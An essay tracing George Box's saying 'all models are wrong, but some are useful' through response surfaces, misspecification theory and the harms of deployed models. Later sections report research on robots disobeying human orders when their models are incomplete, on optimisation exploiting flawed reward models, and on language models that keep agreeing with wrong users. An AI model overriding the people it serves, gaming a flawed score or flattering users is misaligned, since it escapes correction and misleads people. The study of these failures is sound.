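# "All models are wrong, but some are useful", and models that enforce their own assumptions on the world

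## What did George Box say, and what did he mean?

"All models are wrong, but some are useful" is a saying in statistics that most writers credit to the British statistician George E. P. Box (1919–2013). A model is a simplified description of part of the world, in formulas or code, that people use to explain, predict or decide. Every model leaves something out, so none matches the world exactly. Box thought scientists should build simple models anyway and keep checking them against data.

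In June 2021 the American writer Brian Christian applied the saying to machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs build models from data. People use these models to help decide who gets a loan, which patients get extra care and where police patrol. Christian thought the models were wrong in the ordinary way Box had described, and that the danger came from how much power people had given them.

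### A model of a chemical reaction

In 1948 Box went to work for ICI, a large British chemical company whose staff wanted to increase the yield of their processes. Yield is the share of the possible product that a process actually produces, and it depends on settings such as temperature and pressure. Picture a landscape whose height is the yield, with temperature along one side of the map and pressure along the other. Statisticians call this landscape a response surface. The engineers want to find its highest point, but they don't know its shape, and each point they measure requires an experimental run.

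Box and the chemist K. B. Wilson proposed a way to do it in 1951. They approximated a small patch of the landscape with a polynomial, which is a sum of terms in the settings, their squares and their products. When little is known about the true relationship, Box (1999), in *Statistics as a Catalyst to Learning by Scientific Method Part II*, recalled, a polynomial of first or second degree might still serve as "a useful local approximation". For temperature T and pressure P, the second-degree version is:

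yield ≈ b₀ + b₁T + b₂P + b₁₁T² + b₂₂P² + b₁₂TP

The six b's are the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers. Fitting the model means choosing the parameter values that bring its predictions as close as possible to the measured yields, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared differences. The difference that remains at each point is called a residual.

NIST's *Single response*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards institute, works through a case with real numbers, using temperature and reaction time as the two settings. From 13 runs centred on 189.5 °C and 350 minutes, the fitted equation is:

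yield = 72.0 − 11.78x₁ + 0.74x₂ − 7.25x₁² − 7.55x₂² − 4.85x₁x₂

Here x₁ is the number of 30-degree steps from the centre, and x₂ is the number of 50-minute steps. The surface is a dome with its top at about 162 °C and 367 minutes, where the predicted yield is 77.59%. The engineer then ran the process at those settings and got 76.5%.

An error of one percentage point is small enough to run a plant on. Yet the equation can't be the true law of the reaction, because it gives a yield of about minus 29% at 90 degrees above the centre with the time held at 350 minutes. Refitting the six numbers wouldn't fix this, because no quadratic reproduces the chemistry. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its adjustable numbers matches the process that produced the data. The essay *Revisiting ‘All Models are wrong, some are useful’* points out that a polynomial of this kind leaves out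 chemical kinetics and is bound to fail over a wide enough range of temperature and pressure. It can also fail nearer the centre. Polynomials assume a smooth surface, so they are likely to miss a sudden drop in yield, as NIST's *Is there a simple model?* warns.

Suppose the operators now run the plant at 162 °C because the equation gives that as the best setting. The model has been deployed, meaning that its outputs now affect what people or machines do. A year later, the operators retrain the model by fitting the equation again to the year's new measurements. Nearly all of these come from around 162 °C, because that is where the plant has been running. The first version of the model has therefore changed the data used to fit the second, which creates a feedback loop. The loop does little damage in a chemical plant, because the reaction gives the same yield at 162 °C whether or not anybody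 predicted it, and an engineer who suspects that another setting is better can try it.

### Where the sentence comes from

The saying developed in stages. Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company SAS, traced it through the printed record in SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?*. The first half, "all models are wrong", appears twice in Box's 1976 paper "Science and Statistics". The paper expresses the second half in different words. Box wrote that scientists make assumptions "which we know are false but which we believe may be useful nonetheless", and gave the normal distribution and the straight line as examples, neither of which has ever existed in nature. Someone could assemble the famous sentence from the paper by using ellipses, but Wicklin thinks it would be deceitful to say that the paper contains it.

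The full sentence appeared two years later, in a talk Box gave at a US Army Research Office workshop in North Carolina in April 1978. It is a section heading in the printed version, *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979). The example under the heading is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form is informative because it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box saw no need to ask whether such a model is true, only whether it is illuminating and useful.

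The sentence appears again on page 424 of *Empirical Model-Building and Response Surfaces*, the 1987 textbook that Box wrote with Norman Draper. This is the best-known source of the saying, and the passage is about polynomials that approximate an unknown response surface, the same kind of equation that the chemical engineer fitted above.

A second version circulates, in which the practical question about models is "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful". Some websites cite page 424 for it, but Wicklin did not find it there or elsewhere in the book, and asked readers for a proper citation. Two quotation sites, WIST and Today in Science History, put it on page 74. This is compatible with Wicklin's account, which ruled out only page 424. Page 74 is probably right, but quotation sites copy from one another, so the page is worth checking before using the line.

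Others had expressed this idea before Box. The mathematician John von Neumann remarked in 1947 that the truth is too complicated for anything except approximations. In 1960 the Danish statistician Georg Rasch wrote that no model is true, not even Newton's laws, and that what matters is whether a model can be applied. Box contributed the short wording and a fairly definite idea of how scientists should respond to their models being wrong.

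### Parsimony, and mice and tigers

*How useful is a wrong model?* (2026) observes that people often take the saying as permission to use a model that makes sense and gives some insight even though it fits the data imperfectly. The saying also has critics, including the statistician David Cox, who found it unhelpful. Box's 1976 paper is stricter than the slogan. He drew two lessons from the fact that models are wrong, and both give the scientist work to do.

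The first is parsimony. Since no amount of elaboration will produce a correct model, the scientist should look for an economical one. Box later gave three reasons. If the important part of the truth is simple, a complicated model hides what a simple one would show. A model with fewer parameters usually gives more precise estimates from the same data. And there is no natural point at which to stop elaborating. A scientist who starts by assuming normally distributed errors might add a parameter in case extreme errors are more common than assumed, another in case the errors are lopsided, and more in case each error depends on the one or two before it. The scientist could then doubt the shape of the function and the choice of inputs.

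The chemical data show how over-elaboration can worsen a model's predictions. NIST also fitted a cubic model, which has extra terms. It accounts for 89.5% of the variation in yield, against 89.0% for the quadratic, so it fits the existing data slightly better. But when each run is left out in turn and predicted from the others, the quadratic still accounts for 67% of the variation, while the cubic does worse than guessing the average yield every time, because its extra terms fitted chance variation in the 13 runs.

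Box called the second lesson "worrying selectively". Since every model is wrong somewhere, he argued, a scientist must look for what is importantly wrong, and should not worry about mice when there are tigers about. The 1979 paper suggests which faults Box considered important. Statisticians at the time were working hard on methods that could withstand outliers, the occasional wild measurement. Box thought that outliers mattered, but that his colleagues were neglecting equally serious faults, such as serial correlation, where each measurement resembles the one before. Twenty serially correlated measurements may hold no more information than five independent ones, and a scientist who treats all twenty as independent will be far too confident.

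This advice is hard to follow because nobody can tell a mouse from a tiger just by looking at the model. Box's answer was to use the model, see where it fails, and change it. In 1976 he described science as "a motivated iteration between theory and practice" (quoted in WIST), and he never treated the choice of a model as final. After fitting one, the investigator studies the residuals. If they show a pattern, the model has missed something, and the pattern often suggests what. Box also set the point to a Gershwin tune. *Revisiting ‘All Models are wrong, some are useful’* gives a version from memory, in which models describe what we know, but when people look at residuals, "it ain't necessarily so".

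Box illustrated the cycle with a missing car. He leaves work expecting to find his car in its usual space, but it isn't there, so he supposes that a thief has taken it. Then he sees it across the car park, locked and undamaged. A thief is unlikely to have returned it in that state, so whoever moved it must have had a key, which suggests his wife. She would have left a note, and he finds one. Each guess implies something he can check, and when a check fails, he uses the result to make a better guess.

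The habit came from his years at ICI. When Box first suggested statistically designed experiments there, the chemists laughed, because they had tried them. To them, statistics meant one enormous experiment with every factor and range fixed in advance, when they knew least about the process. After a few runs they would see that they needed much higher temperatures, or that some factors did not matter and others were missing, and they would abandon the plan. Box decided they were right, because results in a chemical plant arrive within hours or days, and a method that could not use them was unsuitable there.

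Box distinguished improvement from optimisation for the same reason. An optimiser finds the best settings within a fixed model, and the gains soon diminish. Improvement, as Box meant it, lets people change the formula, the factors and even what they measure as they learn. His example was the early aeroplane. Samuel Langley, a leading expert on aerodynamics, designed two aircraft largely from theory, and both fell into the Potomac. The Wright brothers spent three years working with kites, gliders and then powered machines. In that time they found that a basic formula for lift was wrong, and they corrected it using their own wind tunnel.

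In a 2009 book, excerpted on the web page *All models are wrong, but some are useful* (2024), Box and his colleagues add to the saying by telling readers to ask whether a model is "good enough for this particular application". Usefulness therefore depends on both the model and the job. The quadratic is good enough for choosing a temperature near 160 °C but worthless at 280 °C, so a user has to ask again before using it for a different job.

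### Christian's version

Christian made his remark on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast. *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show*, a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), with which he is affiliated, gives the episode's title as a question about why we give models so much power if they are all wrong. Christian answered that machine-learning models are no more wrong than other models, but that people now let them "enforce the limits of their understanding on the world", according to *Revisiting ‘All Models are wrong, some are useful’*, which takes his answer from the transcript. One of his examples was the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

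The essay fairly replies that the danger is older than machine learning, because people also act on simplified pictures of the world, and powerful people have always made others live with what theirs leave out. But an official with a mistaken picture affects the people who come to that official, while an organisation can apply one model to everybody it deals with. People can also ask the official for reasons. Anyone can read the six coefficients of Box's polynomial and argue about them, but a neural network, the layered kind of model behind much of machine learning, usually has no short formula that a person could study.

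Christian had made a broader form of the argument in *The Alignment Problem* (2020), his book on machine learning and human values. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book's conclusion opens with a Christmas Eve at his father's house, when Christian woke up drenched in sweat because the thermostat was in another room that was open to colder air. In effect, the heating system's model of the house was a single number, the temperature at the thermostat, and it heated the bedroom accordingly. Later in the conclusion he warns that control could pass from people "not to AI or to machines as such but to models", by which he means formal specifications, often numerical, of what exists and what we want. He expected the danger to attract little notice because it is undramatic.

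Box's advice works when the person who discovers the error can act on it. If the engineer's confirmation run had produced 40% instead of 76.5%, the engineer would have discarded the equation that afternoon, after one poor batch. A loan applicant who gets a bad score from a deployed model may know that the score is mistaken, but doesn't own the model, probably can't inspect it, and can't refit or drop it. The lender could do all of that, but a refused application produces no repayment record, so the lender has no residual to examine.

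## Is the saying true, and what does a wrong model tell us?

Taken literally, the saying is hard to dispute, and some statisticians who dislike it complain that it is too obvious to repeat. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) mention Box's sentence but prefer the response of the British statistician David Cox, who objected in 1995 that "the very word model implies simplification and idealization". If models are meant to simplify, calling one wrong because it simplifies is uninformative.

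### Objections to the word "wrong"

The American statistician J. Michael Steele objected to the saying by comparing models to street maps. A street map leaves out nearly everything in the city, but people call it wrong only if it misstates something it is supposed to get right, such as a building's name or the direction of a one-way street. By this standard, many models are right. Steele also disliked that an analyst can quote Box to excuse the continued use of a bad model. Alteryx's *Essentially, all models are wrong, but some models are useful*, an article on the software company's forum, lists the same two complaints, that the saying is obvious and that it serves as an excuse.

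Thad Tarpey reversed the saying in a 2009 conference talk. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, posted the abstract on his blog as *All Models are Right, Most are Useless* (2012). Tarpey sees a model as a way to extract information from data. He argues that it approximates an infinitely complex truth and is useless if the approximation is poor. The ecologist Jeremy Fox commented on the post that models are often useful because they are wrong, since a model that ignores minor factors shows the effect of the major ones more clearly.

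Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, treats a model and its data as parts of one system of beliefs, and argues that nobody can measure how far the model is from uninterpreted reality. Suppose a model gives a footballer's next shot a 13% chance of going in. The shot will either go in or miss, so on one reading the true probability is 0% or 100%. On another, it is the share of goals among similar shots, perhaps 10%, but that figure depends on somebody deciding which shots count as similar, so comparing it with the 13% means comparing one model with another.

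Field data can raise the same difficulty. Amstat News (2015), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, describes measurements of the carbon that soil gives off in the Harvard Forest. The study region has no clear boundaries in space or time and was not sampled at random, but the investigators want to learn about soil beyond it. It isn't clear what a true model of that region would be, yet simple models of the data are useful.

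Gelman defended the saying in a 2008 reply to Steele. He accepted the point about maps but argued that it helps to remind people that their models have flaws. In 2012, a commenter on his blog post *Colorless green facts asserted resolutely* argued that a model is exactly as useful as it is true. Gelman answered that statistical models are so precise that they must be false, even when parts of them are true. His example was the heights of adult Americans, which a mixture of two normal distributions describes closely but not exactly. A normal distribution assigns a probability to every range of heights, including negative ones. No real population will match all of those probabilities, whereas a street map can get every street name right.

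In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Cosma Shalizi make the stronger claim that with enough data, and often a fairly moderate amount, an analyst could reject any model now used in social science at any level of confidence. They still regard fitting models as the crux of data analysis.

The British statistician David Hand argues in *Wonderful Examples, but Let's not Close Our Eyes* (2014) that different purposes call for different models, and that accuracy is only part of usefulness. The scientists who asked for the model also have to understand it and receive it in time. Hand repeats a banker's complaint that one business waited more than 20 months for a statistics professor to build the "Cadillac" of credit-scoring systems when a "Chevrolet" would have done. Elaborate models can also be misspecified in more ways.

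*On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) points out that few people have said exactly what "useful" means. It recommends teaching regression according to whether the question is to describe, predict or find a cause. The type of question affects how wrong a model can be and still be useful. A shop can forecast how many customers will respond to an advertisement with a formula that doesn't resemble how customers decide, provided the forecasts are accurate. If the shop wants to know why they responded, the formula has to be roughly right about causes.

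Much of this disagreement is about a word. Box, Cox, Steele and Tarpey would probably all use the same quadratic to choose a temperature near 160 °C and refuse to use it at 280 °C. The literal reading is true of nearly every statistical model, good or bad, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Hand's reading does help, because it requires people to state what a model is for and then ask whether it is accurate enough for that purpose. Steele's worry about excuses is a fair criticism of the slogan but less fair to Box, who told scientists to look for the serious faults in their models.

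Gelman's point also holds, because data can show that a model is false and roughly how false it is. Bruce Lindsay and Jiawei Liu proposed measuring a model's adequacy by the number of observations a test needs to reliably detect its error, according to Shalizi's notes, *Misspecification in Statistical Models*. A model whose error goes undetected in a million observations will do for most jobs, though perhaps not for one that depends on a very rare event.

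### The closest model in the family

A formula with adjustable numbers describes a family of models, one for each setting of those numbers. When the family is misspecified, meaning that none of its models is true, fitting cannot find a true setting. It still picks a setting, and statisticians have worked out which one.

The standard way to fit a probability model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the setting under which the observed data would have been most probable. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, shows where this leads. Write g for the true distribution of the data and f_θ for the member of the family with setting θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

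D(g ‖ f_θ) = E_g[ log g(X) − log f_θ(X) ]

It is the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) of an observation X under the true distribution g, minus the logarithm of its probability under the model f_θ, averaged over many draws of X from the real process. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Exchanging g and f_θ usually changes the result, so it isn't an ordinary distance.

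Maximum likelihood minimizes this quantity. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of the setting θ approaches E_g[log f_θ(X)], which equals E_g[log g(X)] − D(g ‖ f_θ). The first term is the same for every θ, so the setting with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence. The fit therefore converges to the member of the family closest to the truth, called the Kullback–Leibler projection.

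Suppose a bus comes exactly every ten minutes and passengers turn up at random, so their waits are spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes. An analyst who doesn't know the timetable fits an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times with one adjustable number, its rate. Maximum likelihood sets the rate to one divided by the average wait, so the fitted model has the correct mean of 5 minutes. But it also gives a 13.5% chance of waiting more than ten minutes, which never happens. Data from a million more passengers would make the estimated average more precise, but the 13.5% would barely change. The model is useful for estimating the average wait but not for telling passengers the longest they could wait.

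Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied Bayesian fitting, which gives a probability to every setting of a model and revises these probabilities as data arrive. The probability concentrates on the true setting when the model is correct, but Berk found that with an incorrect model it concentrates on a set that may contain several settings, and it may keep shifting among them.

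Suppose a coin is fair, but an analyst's model allows only two possibilities, that it lands heads a quarter of the time or three quarters of the time. Both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "three quarters" by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so five more heads than tails multiply the odds by 243. After 10,000 tosses the gap between heads and tails is typically around 80, which makes the analyst almost certain of one false answer. Further tosses may make the analyst almost certain of the other.

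Peter Huber independently reached the corresponding result for maximum likelihood at about the same time. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credited both and brought the questions into a single framework. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the Bayesian result to models with infinitely many parameters, showing that the probability again gathers near the settings with the smallest divergence.

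White also found that the standard tests are invalid for a misspecified model, so the usual statements of uncertainty can mislead. In the bus example, the textbook standard error for the rate is about 1.7 times too large. In other cases the textbook error can be too small. Buja and colleagues fitted a linear model of homelessness to 505 census districts in Los Angeles. For the share of industrial property, the usual standard error was 0.32, while a method that doesn't assume the model is correct gave 0.59. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error, which analysts generally want to be above 2, fell from 2.8 to 1.5.

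### One curve, several best lines

Suppose the truth is the curve y = x², but an analyst fits a straight line, y = a + bx, by least squares. If the analyst models the scatter around the line as normal with a constant spread, least squares and maximum likelihood give the same line, so the fitted line is again the closest member of the family. The slope b is the covariance of x and y (the average of their product minus the product of their averages) divided by the variance of x. The intercept a makes the line pass through the point where x and y both equal their averages.

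If the x values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the averages of x, x² and x³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The covariance of x and x² is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/12, and the variance of x is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, so the best line is y = x − 1/6.

If the x values are instead spread evenly over 1 to 2, the three averages become 3/2, 7/3 and 15/4. The covariance is 15/4 − (3/2 × 7/3) = 1/4 and the variance is still 1/12, so the slope is 3 and the best line is y = 3x − 13/6.

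Each line does equally well where its data came from, and neither is ever more than about 0.17 from the curve there. At x = 2 the truth is 4. The second line gives 3.83, but the first gives 1.83, an error 13 times as large as any it made in its own range. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) works out the best line for two more ranges of the same curve, and the slopes differ even in sign:

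| x spreads evenly over | Best straight line | Prediction at x = 2 (truth: 4) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | y = −x − 1/6 | −2.17 |
| −1 to 1 | y = 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 1 to 2 | y = 3x − 13/6 | 3.83 |

Four research teams could fit the same wrong model to different ranges of data, do the arithmetic correctly, and report respectively that y falls with x, has no linear relation to x, rises, and rises steeply. Buja and colleagues think some of the disagreement between published studies may arise this way. A plot of the x values would reveal the cause if there were only one input, but they warn that with many inputs it can become almost impossible to diagnose from the summaries that studies usually publish.

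Collecting more data from the same range doesn't help. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the curve and fit the line to 100 points between 0 and 1, the prediction at x = 2 will be about 1.83, give or take 1. With a million points, the margin shrinks to 0.01, but the prediction is still wrong by more than 2.

If the true relationship were a straight line, every range of x values would give the same line. Buja and colleagues prove that the best line depends on where the x values fall if and only if the true relationship is not linear. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), extends this result to regression of any kind by defining a fit as well specified if it stays the same however the inputs are distributed. An analyst can therefore check a model by fitting it separately to different parts of the data. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain,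 the model is missing something.

The check requires data from different parts of the range. If the x values run only from 0.9 to 1.1, the best line is never more than 0.007 from the curve, and almost any noise would hide the difference. Box's advice to study the residuals helps least here, because they will look fine. Residuals can also look fine when a model has a great many inputs. Buja and colleagues note that in such models they tend to look the way the model assumes they should, whatever the true errors are like.

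The best wrong model is therefore best only for a particular distribution of data, and it can change when that distribution does. A hospital that starts testing younger patients changes which x values come in, and so does a chemical plant that moves to 162 °C based on its own model. Refitting may then give a different line, even though the true curve has not changed.

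## Why does a wrong model do more harm when it chooses the action?

When a model chooses an action, its errors affect what happens next, whereas a wrong weather forecast does not change the weather. The model is also more likely to choose options that it overrates. The harm can therefore be much larger than expected from the model's accuracy on past data.

### Leaving familiar conditions

The straight line fitted between 0 and 1 was nearly right in that range but badly wrong at 2. An analyst who only makes predictions may never need to predict what happens at 2, but a system that acts can move itself to 2.

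Engineers can teach a car to drive by recording what a human driver sees and does, then fitting a model that predicts the driver's action from the view. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from the edge of the road. If a small error takes the car towards the edge, the model has little data for what it sees there and is more likely to err again, which takes the car further out. Small errors can add up in this way until the car no longer drives like the human driver, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. A slightly misaligned grasp by a robot hand can have the same effect. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a low error in copying the expert doesn't guarantee success at the task.

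Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000 steps in familiar conditions. If errors didn't affect later steps, a 1,000-step trip would contain one wrong step on average. In the worst case, the first error leads somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step is wrong too, and the average rises to about 368. The worst-case average for a 100-step trip is about 5, so a trip ten times as long has about 75 times as many wrong steps.

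Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell proved a general bound in 2010, which *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) restates. If the model errs at a rate ε in the situations the expert encounters, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. One factor of T arises because an error can happen at any step, and the other because it can spoil every later step. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) finds that this quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

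Many real tasks are easier than this, since a car that drifts a little can often steer back. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that in some settings, according to recent theory, the guarantee doesn't weaken as the task gets longer. Engineers can also ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner gets into and add the answers to the data, though this takes the expert's time. *Learning When to Stop* instead lets the system abstain when conditions have changed, which leaves part of the task undone.

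### The optimizer's curse

Even in familiar conditions, the option with the highest estimate is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose a chemist compares ten catalysts that all truly give a yield of 70%, measuring each one once with an unbiased error whose standard deviation is 2 points. The errors roughly balance across the ten, but the chemist picks whichever catalyst was overestimated most. On average, the chosen catalyst's measured yield is 73.1%, but it gives 70% in use.

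Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). When the options' true values are equal and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking of three options seems, on average, 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. With ten options, the average overestimate is 1.54 standard deviations.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more, without assuming equal values or normal errors. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so its overestimate averages zero.

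The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen. It weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, they gave an average disappointment of 0.22, which they corrected to 0.54 after a reader found an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Errors that affect all the options alike also weaken the curse. If a company overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing it looks too good, but this does little to change which plan looks best.

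An inflated estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision, as Gelman points out in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). The chemist loses nothing by choosing among ten equal catalysts, but does lose if switching catalysts costs money, because the chemist will pay for a gain that doesn't exist. The chemist also loses when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose years of use have established that the plant's present catalyst gives 71%, while nine new ones, each measured once as before, truly give 70%. At least one of the nine will appear to beat 71% about 96% of the time, so the chemist will nearly always replace the better catalyst with a worse one.

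Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards the value one would have expected beforehand, and more strongly if the estimate is noisy. If new catalysts usually give about 70%, with a standard deviation of 1 point between them, a measurement with an error of 2 points gets a weight of 1²/(1² + 2²), or one fifth. A measured 73% then becomes 70.6%, so the old catalyst stays in use. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those prior expectations. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, the best correction for finding the best treatment may not be the best one for estimating how well the chosen treatment works.

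People make the same mistake without a computer. In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The gap suggests that the companies' estimates were far apart, though it doesn't prove that the winners overpaid.

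*Decision System Engineering* connects the curse to a common way of using language models, in which a program generates many answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. As the number of answers grows, the chosen answer's score keeps rising, but its quality by a more trusted measure rises at first and then falls. Random errors like the chemist's would reduce the benefit of generating more answers, but they wouldn't normally make the chosen answer worse. The fall suggests that the scoring model has systematic errors, and that generating more answers is more likely to produce one that it badly overrates.

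### What the model leaves out

Leaving something out of a model does more damage when the thing left out competes with the things the model counts. Suppose a school has 100 lessons to divide between maths and reading. If it gives a lessons to maths and b to reading, the true value of the timetable is log a + log b (natural logarithms), so each extra lesson in a subject adds less than the one before. The ministry's model of a good school counts only log a, and the school follows the model.

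| Maths lessons (a) | Reading lessons (b) | Model's score, log a | True value, log a + log b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.00 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |

At first the model's advice is good, because the school was teaching too little maths. Past the even split, the score keeps rising but the true value falls. As b approaches zero, the score barely rises, while the true value falls without limit. An inspector who looked only at the early results would have seen the score and the true value rise together.

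*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a general version. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine maximizes a measure that includes only some of these attributes. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the measure ends at its minimum.

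That may be harmless, so the main theorem requires two further conditions. First, loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. Second, at least one uncounted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the person ends up below any level of value chosen in advance, whatever method the machine uses to maximize its measure.

Both conditions matter in the school example. If the value of lessons were a + b, every timetable would have a value of 100, and dropping reading would do no harm. If the law required at least ten reading lessons, the true value could never fall below 6.80. The loss is also unlimited partly because the example uses a logarithm, whereas a real school without reading lessons does serious but finite harm.

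Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the example of a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts or videos to show. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they measure only revenue and engagement. The true value is the sum of the four amounts, and the squares of those amounts can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. Maximizing only the two measured attributes gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

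How hard the system pushes matters as much as how wrong its measure is. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses language models trained on human feedback. A reward model, fitted to people's judgements, scores possible answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

A smaller λ means stronger optimization. The reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable the answer really is, s measures an irrelevant trait that raters also reward, such as a confident tone, and α is the weight on q. If α is 0.4, a good answer with q = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0.4, while a bad answer with q = 0 and s = 1 gets 0.6. If the two answers are equally likely before training, training with λ = 1 reduces the good answer's share from 50% to 45%. Training with λ = 0.1 reduces it to 12%, although the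 reward model's error is the same.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed and imperfect goal about outcomes does worse than one that acts without knowing anything about its surroundings. One of their examples is a program that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, so the grid would keep running as before. Only a competent program could find an extreme way to raise its score. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The proofs assume strong conditions and a goal that stays fixed. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of machines exploiting flawed goals have been benign and that designers can typically correct the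 goal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, too, propose correcting the goal along the way. If the ministry looked again at the even split and began to count reading, the loss would never start. They prove that regular updates keep improving matters as long as the measure covers what people currently care about most, the machine wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the measure. People must also remain able to change the measure. Their other remedy is to forbid the machine from affecting anything the measure leaves out, which is hard when nobody has a list of those things.

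### Guessing what people want

Since nobody can write down everything that people care about, researchers have tried to make machines infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goals that would best explain a person's behaviour. Brian Christian described the idea in a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *#92*) and said that a machine should treat even an explicit goal as only evidence of what people want. A machine should therefore sometimes disobey. If a driver reaching for a drink knocks the autopilot's off button while nobody is holding the wheel, the car is probably right to keep steering.

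Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when a robot does better by disobeying. In each round, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The person knows the goal but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot knows which features of an action could matter, such as speed or safety, and uses the orders to infer how much the person cares about each. If the robot's model is correct, an ideal version of this robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better whenever the person is imperfect.

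The result changes when the robot's list of features is too short. Suppose someone orders a robot to take the longer route because a baby is asleep in a room on the shorter one. The robot's model contains only time and battery use. The longer route is worse on both, so no weighting of the two justifies the order, and the robot treats it as a mistake and goes through the baby's room. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. If designers are unsure which features matter, they should therefore include too many rather than too few.

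A robot whose model includes only a few possible goals can also become confident in the wrong one. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot's model included the distance to a laptop but not to a person. Some paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred from these with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop.

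Bobu and colleagues were testing a way to detect such gaps. The usual method assumes that people act roughly in line with one of the goals on the list, and estimates which one. Their method also estimates how closely the person's behaviour follows any of them. If even the best candidate explains the behaviour poorly, the robot should treat the real goal as missing from the list and learn little from the input. This worked when the paths that avoided the person didn't also avoid the laptop. In a further study with 12 participants, the method reduced unintended learning when people corrected something outside the robot's model, and did no measurable harm when they corrected something inside it. A longer list can make gaps harder to detect, because a flexible model can explain almost any single demonstration as a slightly noisy version of behaviour it already covers.

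The model of how people behave can also be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that inverse reinforcement learning then still gives a definite answer, but that this may not be the person's real goal. Work on inference has usually assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption because people learn as they go. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot state in ordinary language which preferences it has inferred. That would have helped with the coffee, since anyone told that the robot was protecting the laptop could have corrected it.

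A wrong model can also persist because of the actions it recommends. Which wrong model fits best depends on the data collected, and a system's actions partly determine what those data are. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose actions produce data that best fit a wrong model, which then recommends the same actions. The main example is a language model that can't distinguish approval from accuracy and so keeps agreeing with users who are wrong. In experiments on six families of language models, safe behaviour appeared only within narrow ranges of the rewards offered. The results match the theory, though a language model might flatter people for other reasons, such as imitating flattery in its training text.

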